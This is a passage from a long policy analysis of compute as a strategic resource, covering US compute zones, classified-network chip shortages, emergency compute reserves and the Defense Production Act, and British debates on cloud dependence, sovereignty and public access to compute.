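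One objection is that the zones would favour the largest firms. If a whole site draws twice the rated power of its chips, 5 gigawatts can run about 3.6 million H100s. At $45,000 each, the chips would cost around $160 billion, which only a few companies could raise. Those companies would get public loans and quicker permits, while a smaller cloud company with a 50-megawatt site would wait in the ordinary queue. Over time, this could further increase the big companies' share of compute.

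Supporters can reply that the government should begin with the largest developers because they hold the models most worth stealing. That argument supports strict security rules for the largest sites more strongly than faster permits for their owners. Lowering the minimum size to qualify, or requiring owners to rent some capacity to smaller developers, would reduce the largest developers' advantage without weakening security.

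The Trump administration has adopted much of the help for developers but little of what they would give in return. It offers land and faster permits, and it dropped Biden's clean-power condition, which IFP had criticised. In the Action Plan, it only asks agencies to work with developers on protecting their models, and a company that declines can still apply for federal land.

### Compute for spies and soldiers

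The government has more control over computers that handle its secrets. It plans new technical standards for data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the Commerce Department's standards institute are to write them with industry. The computing roadmap that Trump ordered in NSPM-11 was due by early September 2026.

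The need became public in May 2026. The intelligence agencies did not have enough advanced chips to run the newest models on classified networks, according to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Although the United States has most of the world's AI compute, the shortage kept the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others from testing or using the latest versions of ChatGPT on those networks.

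Even if Congress had paid immediately, the agencies would have waited a long time for the new capacity. Classified networks never connect to the public internet and run in physically separate data centres, many of them owned by Amazon, so a company cannot simply move classified work into a spare commercial data centre. The agencies had also not set aside enough money in earlier years to equip the classified data centres for Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a great deal of power.

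The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to deal with the shortage, roughly three times what Britain plans to spend on public compute by 2030. In May 2026 this was still a proposal, and agencies could not spend any of the money until Congress appropriated it. The administration could act sooner on a further $800 million, which it was already reprogramming, meaning that it was moving funds Congress had provided for something else.

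The figures in the Pentagon's budget request for the 2027 financial year, which began on 1 October 2026, are likewise amounts the department wants. Congress may raise them, cut them or attach conditions before appropriating the money, and the department must then sign contracts before anyone installs chips.

Earlier in May, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, published by the War Department (the administration's new name for the Defense Department), covers networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the grades for secret and more sensitive information. The companies agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology. The agreements show which companies may supply classified networks, but the department published no prices or amounts of compute.

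Anthropic was missing from the list because it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful use", and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Yet Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, allowed the NSA to keep using Anthropic's Mythos, partly because chips were in short supply and the model could run on the older ones the agency already had. Officials were finishing a contract that would bar the use of Mythos on Americans' data.

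### Selling the whole stack

On the day he released the Action Plan, Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program within 90 days. Groups of companies propose a package for a foreign market that includes chips, data centres, models and applications. If the Commerce Department selects a package, the group gets priority status and help from several agencies, which can offer loans, loan guarantees and insurance against political or commercial risks. A committee under the secretary of state coordinates this help.

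The programme promotes exports but cannot override the export controls. A group that wins priority status for a project in Indonesia still needs chip export licences, which BIS might refuse. Officials must also be satisfied with the project's security.

In the five countries that BIS added to the licence list in November, local companies need a licence for advanced chips, but American-owned ones generally do not. American cloud companies can therefore build there more quickly than local competitors. This gives the United States more control over where the chips end up and how people use them, but a government that hoped to own its AI data centres may instead get one owned by Amazon or Microsoft. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the export controls could face import restrictions or stricter controls, which is a risk for any buyer of the package.

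### A research programme among the security measures

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives academics access to computing, models, data and software. The National Science Foundation began it as a pilot in January 2024, under an order by Biden that Trump later rescinded. The Trump administration kept the pilot and says it wants a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run it.

The British government pays for the machines in its AIRR and decides who uses them, whereas NAIRR mostly brings together capacity that federal agencies and companies already have and offers researchers a share. The American approach costs less and lets a researcher use several kinds of machine. But if companies decide not to renew their contributions, the American government has fewer computers of its own to use instead.

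The US government also wants NAIRR to help create a financial market for compute. Companies that want a lot of compute often have to sign long contracts with hyperscalers, which few academics or start-ups can afford. Spot and forward markets would make smaller purchases easier. A university could buy 10,000 GPU-hours on the spot market when it needed them, or sign a forward contract in March that fixed the price of hours it would use in September. In a shortage, though, companies would probably outbid universities.

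Officials connect NAIRR to national strategy by placing it in the Action Plan's section on open models, which they want to become global standards. The programme has little to do with keeping compute from rivals. Its founders did not need the open-model justification, and a researcher who uses NAIRR to test a medical model does not need it either.

### Which powers depend on national security

Officials describe almost all these instruments as ways to win the AI race, but only some of them need a security reason in law.

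| Instrument | Main legal basis | Does it need a security reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes, or a foreign-policy reason |
| Ban on adversary components | Emergency economic powers | Yes |
| Federal land and faster permits | Land and environmental laws | No |
| Orders to keep power stations open | Federal Power Act | No, but they need an energy emergency |
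| Compute for classified networks | Appropriations and contracts | Not for buying chips, but secrecy rules do |
| AI Exports Program | Presidential order and export-finance laws | No |
| NAIRR | Science agencies' budgets | No |
| Special Compute Zones (proposed) | Mainly the Defense Production Act | Yes, for the strongest exemptions |

Citing national security also lets officials move faster. BIS can change export controls without the public notice and comment that most American regulations require, and its H200 policy took effect the day it was published. The policy permitted more sales to China, but it was still exempt from Trump's requirement that agencies repeal ten regulations for every new one, on the ground that its main benefit was to national security.

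But BIS has only the powers Congress has granted it, even when it has a good security reason to act. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside the export rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control such services. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the new session in January 2027.

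BIS now says that the 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals, and has invited companies that broke it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". A court would be more likely to uphold a licence requirement for shipping new chips than control over a foreign company that rents out chips it already owns. Getting to court would be difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual judicial review of agency rules. A company would probably have to show that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers under the Act.

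## Plans to hold computing power ready for an emergency

Some American officials and advisers want the government to decide before a crisis which computers it can call on, who may use them and who must give way. Officials first proposed this as a lesson of the pandemic, but by 2026 its most prominent supporters were presenting it as preparation for war.

### The pandemic consortium and the reserve

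In March 2020, American agencies, universities and technology companies formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium to give virus researchers time on supercomputers. By October 2021 it had 43 members from many countries and more than 600 petaFLOPS (0.6 exaFLOPS) of computing power, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). (This figure is not comparable with the AIRR's 21 AI exaFLOPS because supercomputer operators usually count slower, more precise arithmetic.) Reviewers had considered over 180 proposals and accepted more than 100, on subjects from the structure of the virus to the delivery of medical supplies.

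The consortium had a working system within a week, largely because the National Science Foundation already had a process for reviewing requests. But its members had signed no formal agreements, so they supported only research that scientists could publish openly, which excluded much of the private work on treatments. The council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, also thought earlier contact with health and disaster agencies would have helped patients more.

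The members lent machines that other scientists were already using, so those scientists' projects had to wait. The staff who ran the machines took on the emergency work in addition to their usual duties. The council worried that such delays could harm the country's long-term competitiveness, but it did not estimate how much work the emergency projects had displaced.

The US National Science and Technology Council proposed a permanent National Strategic Computing Reserve to make the response to the next emergency less improvised. A small programme office would sign agreements with computer owners, write criteria for starting and ending an activation, and run at least one exercise a year. When a crisis met the criteria, the office would ask a separate federal body to approve activation. If the body agreed, the office would match researchers' proposals to suitable machines. The reserve was intended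 for emergencies such as hurricanes, pandemics, chemical spills and space missions in trouble.

The office and its software would cost about $4 million a year. The larger expense is spare capacity, which the council put at 20% of what an agency spends on computing. The extra machines would do ordinary work until an emergency, when the agency would have to hand over a much larger share of its whole system. The spare capacity would therefore reduce the loss to its own users but not prevent it. For example, if an agency needed 10,000 chips and bought 12,000, giving up 6,000 in an emergency would leave its own users with 6,000, or 60% of what they needed.

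The council had asked the public for ideas and received only seven responses. In one, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, warned that an emergency might disable the reserve's machines. It also argued that owners should not be able to opt out once their machines matched a need.

The reserve now has a pilot office, whose members include the Defense and Energy departments, the Army, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists the office's activities as a report on a tabletop exercise in December 2024 and a workshop in March 2025. NITRD describes standby infrastructure and approved access rules as goals. An exercise can show officials where a plan would fail, but the reserve also needs owners who have agreed to make their machines available.

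### The same idea in wartime

The council had written mainly for scientists, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 applied the idea to the military. Defense One (2025) reported that the administration wanted to codify the Pentagon's "priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency".

The 38-day air war against Iran in early 2026 made the proposal more urgent. American forces struck about 13,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets and plan missions. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said afterwards that his biggest fear was whether the department could keep up with its own troops' demand for computing, not the adversary. DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*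 quotes him promising to expand capacity at every level of classification.

The war also showed that data centres can be targets. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that Iranian drones and missiles had targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. His department's response, which he calls the AI Arsenal, would have national centres of over 100 megawatts, regional centres of over 10 megawatts, and movable units of up to 1 megawatt that can work without a network connection. Using small, replaceable units spreads the risk, an approach that would be familiar to British planners, although these units have a military purpose.

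David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, warned that a shortage of data storage and computing in a future war "could be catastrophic" (Ma, 2026, *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war*). That is plausible for forces that plan around AI, but computing was not the only limit in the Iran war. On its first day, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school, reportedly because of outdated intelligence, which faster processing doesn't correct.

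### What the token figures measure

Officials have often described the war's demand for computing in tokens, the short pieces of text, such as parts of words, that a language model reads or writes. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026) mistakenly calls tokens individual mathematical operations. An H100 chip can do 20 billion such operations in about ten microseconds, whereas processing 20 billion tokens takes a substantial amount of computing.

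| Published figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 billion tokens a day | Maven's peak daily use | Breaking Defense |
| 4,425% | Rise in peak daily tokens | Breaking Defense |
| 894 million tokens a day | "Agentic workflows" only, meaning work done by AI agents | DefenseScoop |
| 89% and 38% | Monthly rise in classified and unclassified use of Maven | Breaking Defense |
| Fourfold | Rise in users in Stanley's written statement, but in "network utilization" in his speech | Stanley, DefenseScoop |
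| Eightfold | Rise in "daily AI data consumption", which Stanley does not define | Stanley |

The two daily totals differ by a factor of 22 but do not conflict, because one is a peak for the whole system and the other covers only one kind of use. The 4,425% rise is large partly because it started from a low base. If it ended at the 20 billion peak, the earlier peak was only about 440 million tokens, roughly what 1,800 heavy users of a commercial AI service would use in a day at Breaking Defense's rate of 250,000 each.

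A token count gives a rough estimate of power use. Nvidia says that a megawatt of its Hopper chips, the H100's generation, produces at most 180,000 tokens a second. At that rate, the 20 billion tokens of Maven's busiest day would have needed about 1.3 megawatts. The real requirement was surely higher, since demand comes in bursts and large models run more slowly. But even at a tenth of Nvidia's rate, Maven would have needed only 13 megawatts that day. The world's AI compute totals tens of gigawatts, and the United States has most of it.

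This estimate leaves out model training, other military systems and probably much of the analysis of drone video. Even so, it suggests that the Pentagon was short of machines that could handle secret data, as the intelligence agencies were in May 2026, and that a national shortage of compute was not the cause. A reserve of ordinary commercial chips would not solve the Pentagon's shortage unless the sites were already prepared for classified work.

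### Chips that wait

The most direct way to prepare is to buy chips, install them in secure buildings and leave them idle until a crisis. They would be available almost at once, no existing users would lose access to make room, and no company could refuse to hand them over. The drawback is the cost, because chips lose value even when idle.

At the Institute for Progress's estimate of $45,000 each, including a share of the data centre, 10,000 H100s would cost the government $450 million. In this example, the chips last four years and the only emergency in that time lasts 38 days, as long as the Iran air war. Electricity and staff would cost extra but are left out here.

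- In 38 days, the chips supply 9.12 million GPU-hours, at about $49 each.
- If they had run for the full four years, each GPU-hour would have cost about $1.28.

Each hour of emergency computing therefore costs about 38 times as much as an hour on a busy machine. That cost may be acceptable for a small reserve that protects lives, just as a fire engine is worth having although it is usually parked.

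But chips become obsolete much faster than fire engines. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, new chips costing $225 million could replace the whole stock after two years, and chips costing about $113 million could do so after four. The halving rate is an assumption, and a shortage could push prices up instead. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Nvidia claims that its Vera Rubin racks do 30 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation on tasks for coding agents. This is a seller's figure for a favourable task, but if the true gain is even a third as large, running old chips would waste most of a secure site's scarce electricity.

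Katherine Carroll, a major in the US Space Force, opposes large stockpiles for similar reasons in *The US military needs a commercial backup plan* (2026), republished by QOSHE from The Hill. She adds that the government would have to compete with commercial buyers for chips at a time of record demand, and might still not have enough chips for a war with China.

### Borrowing commercial machines

Carroll and others would rather have the military borrow chips that companies already use. Their model is the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines promise aircraft for emergencies and in return can compete for the military's peacetime transport business. In a crisis, the Pentagon gets aircraft without owning them, and passengers have flights cancelled. The science council made the same comparison in 2021.

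The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), a Washington policy group, proposed a military version in August. Andreas Theodoropoulos, who presented it, wants the Pentagon to agree terms with commercial data centres, then secure and certify the centres in peacetime so that they can switch to classified work in a war. He argues that a war with China would need far more compute than the Pentagon has planned for, even though it has requested nearly $30 billion for AI infrastructure in the 2027 financial year.

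A commercial data centre is harder to convert to military use than an airliner, which can carry soldiers with little alteration. Secret work currently has to run on physically separate machines that only American citizens can tend, while commercial sites may employ foreign nationals. Theodoropoulos proposes preparing the buildings beforehand. Carroll proposes relaxing the rule in an emergency and relying on software to separate secret work from everything else and erase it afterwards. She notes that Google already protects sensitive but unclassified government data this way. She concedes that software controls can fail, but thinks the risk may be worth taking if the military could retrain a model in days instead of weeks.

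Preparing the sites looks safer, because the start of a war is a very bad time to discover a flaw in the software. It also costs more, because companies must pay for guards, screened staff and modifications at sites that may never do any secret work. The Pentagon would presumably have to cover those costs through a retainer or regular business. In most cases this would still be cheaper than keeping chips idle, because companies would earn money from them until the emergency.

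The contracts would also have to specify whose work stops. Taking training clusters first would be sensible, because stopping inference cuts users off immediately. However, this approach has limits because the largest clusters belong to the developers whose models the military wants to improve.

The civilian and military reserves could also compete for the same machines, and a second reserve would add little if both had contracted for the same chips. If an enemy attacked hospital networks during a war, public health agencies and military planners would both need computing power urgently. In the council's design, a federal body outside the programme office would approve the rules for sharing capacity, whereas the Action Plan mentions priority only for the Defense Department.

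Contracts might also make the sites more attractive targets. Iran attacked commercial data centres even without such a scheme, and an enemy would have more reason to attack one it knew would switch to military work. Spreading the reserve across many sites would reduce this risk but would mean certifying more of them.

### Ordering companies to put the government first

The government could also wait for a crisis and then compel companies to help. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two relevant powers in Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950.

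A priority order, or "rated order", puts the government ahead of other customers for something a company already sells. Agencies use these orders routinely, including for software and IT services. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 544.1B* (2026) states that a supplier must fulfil a rated order even if this harms its performance on existing unrated orders. A cloud company with a full data centre could therefore have to break its commitments to other customers.

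The allocation power is much broader. It lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. Officials rationed copper and aluminium this way during the Korean War but have barely used the power since, so nobody knows how far courts would let a president apply it to data centres.

Rozenshtein notes that companies can normally reject a priority order for a service they do not perform. This seriously limits the use of such orders for military computing. A company that rents out ordinary cloud machines could argue that classified hosting is a different service, and the Pentagon would then have to rely on the untested allocation power. Even if the Pentagon won, the company's data center would not be ready for classified work. Priority orders would work better for ordinary computing, such as hurricane forecasting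 or pandemic research, and the Defense Production Act now covers natural hazards as well as war.

The Act is also an uncertain basis for such plans because Congress has to keep renewing it. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* reports that most of the Act's powers lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress later restored them until 30 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would extend them for five years but add conditions for using Title I. ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* suggests that a stopgap funding law has extended the Act only to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the law had been signed in early September.

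Contracts look like the best way to secure most emergency capacity, since they avoid the cost of idle chips and let both sides prepare. A small government stock of chips makes sense for secret work that cannot wait a few hours. Priority orders are a useful fallback if a company breaks its contract or the emergency requires more computing power than planned.

### Is compute like oil?

Four days after the New York Times reported the intelligence agencies' chip shortage, OpenAI wrote to congressional leaders asking them to treat compute as a strategic resource. Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, defines "strategic compute" as a dedicated, ready supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical operators. He acknowledges differences but compares it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the oil the US government stores in case of disruptions or foreign pressure.

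The comparison with oil has some merit. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, published by the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that compute resembles oil because it is scarce, concentrated, controllable and useful to both armies and economies. The compute supply chain is, if anything, more concentrated than oil's because it relies on one Taiwanese manufacturer. Lehane is also right that models improve within months while new computing sites take much longer to build, so a government that waits until it needs a model may have nowhere to run it.

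A country cannot store compute as it stores oil. Oil kept for ten years still holds about the same energy, but a chip's unused hours cannot be recovered, and the chip itself falls behind newer ones. However, installed chips can keep working for years if deliveries stop, whereas cars and power stations would soon need the oil reserve because oil can be burned only once. The country's working data centres are therefore already a kind of reserve, but there is no rule for redirecting them in an emergency.

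Computing power is more like refining capacity than crude oil. When Trump used the Defense Production Act in October 2026 to put $150 million into fuel production, an industry adviser told CBS News, in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, that American refining had no spare capacity and that adding more would take months or longer. A full data centre has the same problem. The government can build spare capacity in advance or decide which customers to serve first, but it cannot store computing or refining for later use.

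Lehane's more specific request, for compute that is "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control", fits this better than his comparison does. Refreshing the compute would mean replacing the chips regularly, so the reserve would need a permanent programme of purchases rather than a single one.

OpenAI would benefit from such a programme because it sells the models that would run on the machines, and it is one of the eight companies with agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Lehane promotes two of its cybersecurity products in the letter, and his main example of success is a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory that ran OpenAI's o3. The shortage is real, as the reporting on the intelligence agencies shows, but OpenAI is a poor judge of how much the government should buy. An independent estimate would be based on the number of chips needed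 for the tasks that must continue in a crisis, which might be far smaller than a supplier would suggest.

### What Britain could do

Britain's broadest emergency powers are in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows the government to make regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or when war or terrorism threatens the country's security. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including letting the government requisition property. They must be urgently needed and proportionate, and they lapse within 30 days, or sooner if Parliament refuses to approve them.

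The Act lists health services, energy and communications among the things it protects, but not compute. If a failure of computing threatened hospitals, ministers could probably order a British data centre to run NHS work first, but they could not use the same power on a data centre in Virginia. They would also be improvising, since engineers would still have to work out which jobs to stop and whether a hospital's software would run on the remaining machines. The government did not use Part 2 of the Act even during the pandemic, when it relied on other laws.

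Two recent policies could supply some of the missing detail. The government says it would redirect the AIRR to urgent research in an emergency, and the Data Centre Covenant asks operators to join exercises in prioritising essential services. Both are statements of policy, not legal duties. To become an allocation plan, they would need a ranked list of services, an official with authority to apply it, and contracts that require operators to comply.

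In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, examined a different danger: emergencies that AI causes or worsens, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. According to *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary by Nathan Gevao of the law firm Burges Salmon, the think tank concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and that companies' voluntary commitments were fragile.

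The 2004 Act is broad, but emergency regulations are a last resort, and officials who know little about a company's models would struggle to write good regulations overnight. The centre wanted an AI bill to require companies to report serious incidents, and to let ministers demand information, direct companies' actions and restrict access to models during a crisis. It also wanted regular exercises with the leading AI companies, modelled on Britain's planning for biological threats.

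These powers would do little to increase the supply of compute, and one of them could reduce it. If a model were helping attackers break into power stations, ministers might order its developer to switch it off, and any hospital that used the same model would lose it too. A British plan would therefore need to find machines for essential services when compute runs short, and another model for those services when the government has shut theirs down.

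## The case against both framings

Plans to expand, protect or reserve compute rest on the idea that it is strategic. Some critics say this is false, because most compute is an ordinary business input. Others accept that compute matters to the country but argue that describing it in terms of security or resilience does harm. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a power station is important to national security, but its owner could use that fact to resist a pollution rule.

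### Security as an argument against regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that American officials and companies have come to treat safety rules as something the country must give up to stay ahead of China. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". People can reasonably disagree about how much testing a developer must do, for example, but if they believe stricter rules mean defeat by China, only the most lenient requirement looks patriotic.

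Much of the evidence comes from letters that companies sent the Trump administration in March 2025 about its AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly on security grounds. The letters show that companies use the security argument, but not that officials would have regulated more without it. Anthropic also cited security, but to ask the government to get better at assessing powerful models.

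Governments' actions are a better test. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters of the moratorium said the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, but Congress did not enact it. Trump rescinded Biden's main order on AI, calling its requirements a threat to American technological leadership, but a new president from the other party might have rescinded it anyway.

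The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, traces the arms-race argument back to the mid-2010s. Opponents used it against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on accountability for AI. Most bills fail in Congress, even when nobody invokes a foreign rival, so these cases are weak evidence that the argument caused the failures.

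The AI Now Institute also notes that export controls have closed a huge market to companies such as Nvidia and Oracle. Officials have used national security to justify some of the most intrusive rules that AI companies face, including chip licences and the order that made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026. The security argument seems to help companies resist privacy and competition rules while exposing them to trade controls.

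Politicians who favour light regulation reply that rules weaken the country. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems, but argues that deregulation brings little advantage because leads don't last, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Those figures date from early 2025 at the latest, and countries whose models get similar test scores can still differ greatly in how many users they can serve.

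A security framing does not have to lead to deregulation either. In his 2024 memorandum, Biden called for both an American lead in AI and detailed safeguards, and Democrats in Congress have argued that well-designed rules would help the country lead. The harm Abiri describes depends on the further belief that safety rules slow AI development more than their benefits justify.

### Safety standards for military AI

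In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute make a related argument about military systems. They think talk of an arms race has let AI developers replace established safety standards with weaker ones. They compare AI with nuclear technology, whose engineers set limits on risk even during a real arms race.

Their main example is Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had helped develop the Hiroshima bomb. He proposed that nuclear power should expose a person to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, with a design target at least a thousand times lower. The upper limit was not strict, since about 34,000 people would die each year if every American faced it, but people could check and dispute the number. Starr thought that technical experts in a democracy should measure the risk and let others decide how much society would accept.

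No public body has agreed such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap, and have borrowed engineering terms such as "safety case" but changed their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and nobody can judge that without an agreed limit.

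The argument is mostly historical and conceptual. It identifies a real gap and a change in vocabulary, but clearer evidence of an effect would be a weapon that officials approved after it failed a test they used to enforce. The nuclear comparison is also less direct than it seems, because Starr's limit was for power stations, whereas a commander has to weigh the danger of an unreliable system against the danger of fighting without it.

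The shift towards speed in Trump's memorandum of June 2026 is the closest thing to an observed effect. Officials have not answered the paper directly. The memorandum's testing requirement partly answers it, but requiring tests does not determine how reliable a system must be before soldiers can use it.

Khlaaf and Myers West also say that AI developers have taken over decisions about acceptable risk from democratic institutions. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic does not fit this account, because the company wanted tighter limits on the use of its models and the government refused them.

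They dispute that there is an AI arms race comparable to the nuclear one. Their case for firm standards does not depend on this, because an unreliable targeting system endangers the side using it whether or not China is racing to build one.

### Paying foreign suppliers for independence

Critics of British policy have firmer evidence, because they can trace ownership. In an early 2024 essay, the AI Now Institute called the idea of an AI arms race a "fantasy of independence" that hid Britain's dependence on Silicon Valley. Its main example was DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Excluding DeepMind reduced Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers from 7.2% to 1.9%. DeepMind gave access to compute as a reason for agreeing to the sale.

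That essay was about Conservative governments that wanted Britain to be an AI "superpower", so it criticised the language of competition, not resilience. The dependence has continued since the language changed. In the 2023–24 financial year, 95% of the more than 1,100 public bodies covered by Computer Weekly's *Breaking the stranglehold* spent money on hyperscalers' cloud services.

The British government spends about £1 billion a year on cloud services, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, said that Amazon and Microsoft might supply as much as 80% of them, and that officials did not know the exact share. Within the past year, the tax authority gave Amazon a ten-year contract worth £473 million, and the Ministry of Defence agreed a £400 million deal with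 Google. The two contracts total £873 million, far more than the Sovereign AI fund.

Most of these payments are not subsidies, since departments get a service in return. Departments were buying American cloud services well before Kendall made resilience her theme, so sovereignty language did not cause the payments. Judging by the figures, the new language has not yet changed where most of the money goes. The competition regulator estimated that Britain could be paying up to £500 million a year more for cloud services than it would in a more competitive market, according to Computer Weekly's *UK reliance on US big tech companies is ‘national security risk’*.

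Foreign suppliers use this vocabulary too. The AI Now Institute credits Nvidia with coining "sovereign AI" and sees the term as a way for the company to find customers beyond the hyperscalers. In *How the UK Is Turning Sovereign AI Ambition Into Action*, Nvidia openly presents its own technology as the means to achieve sovereign AI.

British cloud companies make the same complaint as the critics, and would profit if ministers acted on it. Boost (2026), who runs the British cloud provider Civo, argues in *Why Westminster must treat compute as critical national infrastructure* that the government should change its investment policy to avoid foreign vulnerabilities. Data centres have been critical national infrastructure since 2024, but that status protects American-owned sites as well as British ones, so it does not by itself bring Civo any business. Civo also commissioned the survey reported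 in ITPro's *Two thirds of UK enterprises want to ditch US cloud providers*. It has a commercial interest in publicising the finding that 58% of respondents were concerned about their AI providers' legal jurisdiction.

There are also commercial interests on the other side. *The UK's AI Strategy Risks Entrenching the Power of Big Tech* (Kirkwood, 2025) points out that Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and the foundation of Oracle founder Larry Ellison have all funded the Tony Blair Institute. Ellison's foundation gave over £52 million in 2023. The institute maintains editorial independence, but its plan for about ten new AI data centres would suit Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

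Some critics do not sell cloud services. ai@cam has warned of "managed dependence", and the free-expression group Article 19 wrote to Burnham in July 2026 with similar concerns. Article 19 complains in *Unhook the UK economy from Big Tech's cables* (2026) that the competition regulator found that Microsoft and Amazon controlled more than three-quarters of the British cloud market, then failed to take meaningful action.

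Ministers reply that they never promised to do without foreign suppliers. *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* (Shehadi, 2026) reports that Kendall insisted her policy was not "isolationism". A government spokesperson said that departments must consider the risk of relying too much on any one supplier. According to Computer Weekly, official guidance even allows public bodies to use overseas cloud services for resilience. That is a sensible precaution against a fire or power cut in Britain, but not against a decision by the US government.

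Buying British would also be difficult and perhaps expensive. OVHcloud, the French company often cited as a European alternative, had revenue of about €1 billion in 2025, compared with $128 billion for Amazon's cloud business. If other governments also favoured their own suppliers, British exporters would suffer. The trade body techUK estimates that proposed European Union rules of this kind could cost Britain £19.6 billion to £22.3 billion over five years, according to ITPro's *New EU cloud sovereignty laws could lock British firms out of public contracts*. The estimate comes from an interested party and is for modelled lost sales in Europe rather than the cost of a British rule, but it shows what British companies could lose from retaliation.

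Few of these critics object to describing the problem as one of resilience. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, calls British dependence on foreign technology companies an urgent matter of national security, but it objects to what the government buys.

### Who gets to use public compute

A government could own a secure, reliable supercomputer that does very little for most people. In *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) therefore want to judge public compute by who gets access and how the public benefits. Their report for the Ada Lovelace Institute draws on two expert roundtables and interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts on schemes in Canada, the European Union, India, Britain and the United States.

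Davies and Vipra found that most public compute schemes mainly serve academic researchers. A scheme may also keep helping the same small group, because those users already know how to apply and how to run large machines. Research machines may be a poor fit for public bodies, which often want compute for a specific service with strict rules on data. Davies and Vipra also warn of "value capture", in which taxpayers fund the compute and private companies keep most of the gains. This can happen through suppliers, since very few companies make AI chips, or through users who turn publicly funded research into private products.

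They suggest requiring users to publish their findings and share their trained models, while leaving them free to build commercial products later. Independent boards with members from universities, civil society and smaller companies could allocate computing time by published criteria, and officials could face a waiting period before taking jobs in the industry. The concern about influence is reasonable. Kirkwood notes that the chief executive of Microsoft UK became chair of the government's industrial strategy council in October 2024, the same month that Microsoft agreed a five-year deal to supply the public sector with discounted software and cloud services.

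This evidence shows how schemes work and where they could go wrong, but not how much public benefit any of them has produced or how much more a different set of users would have achieved. Conditions can also drive users away. A start-up that must share its model may prefer to rent a commercial machine, and one that cannot afford to may leave for a country with fewer conditions.

More chips would not necessarily widen access. TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* describes a British start-up that needs 500 GPUs for eight weeks, or 672,000 GPU-hours, while large providers increasingly want contracts that last years. It also cites an analysis of about 23,000 cloud clusters that found average GPU use of only 5%. The author works for io.net, which sells computing time and so has a commercial interest in promoting flexible rental. But if the figure is even roughly right,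 many smaller users lack suitable contracts even though plenty of chips are idle.

In the UK government's update to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, ministers said that AI must "work for everyone", but they have not said how they would measure this. *Acceleration is not a strategy* (2026), from the centre-left think tank IPPR, observes that governments have struggled to say what it would mean for AI to go well. Davies and Vipra face the same difficulty, because "public benefit" is as open to interpretation as "resilience". They do not deny that compute matters for security or sovereignty, but they say that those aims leave out the question of who benefits. A minister could accept this without giving up either framing.

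### Is most compute strategic at all?

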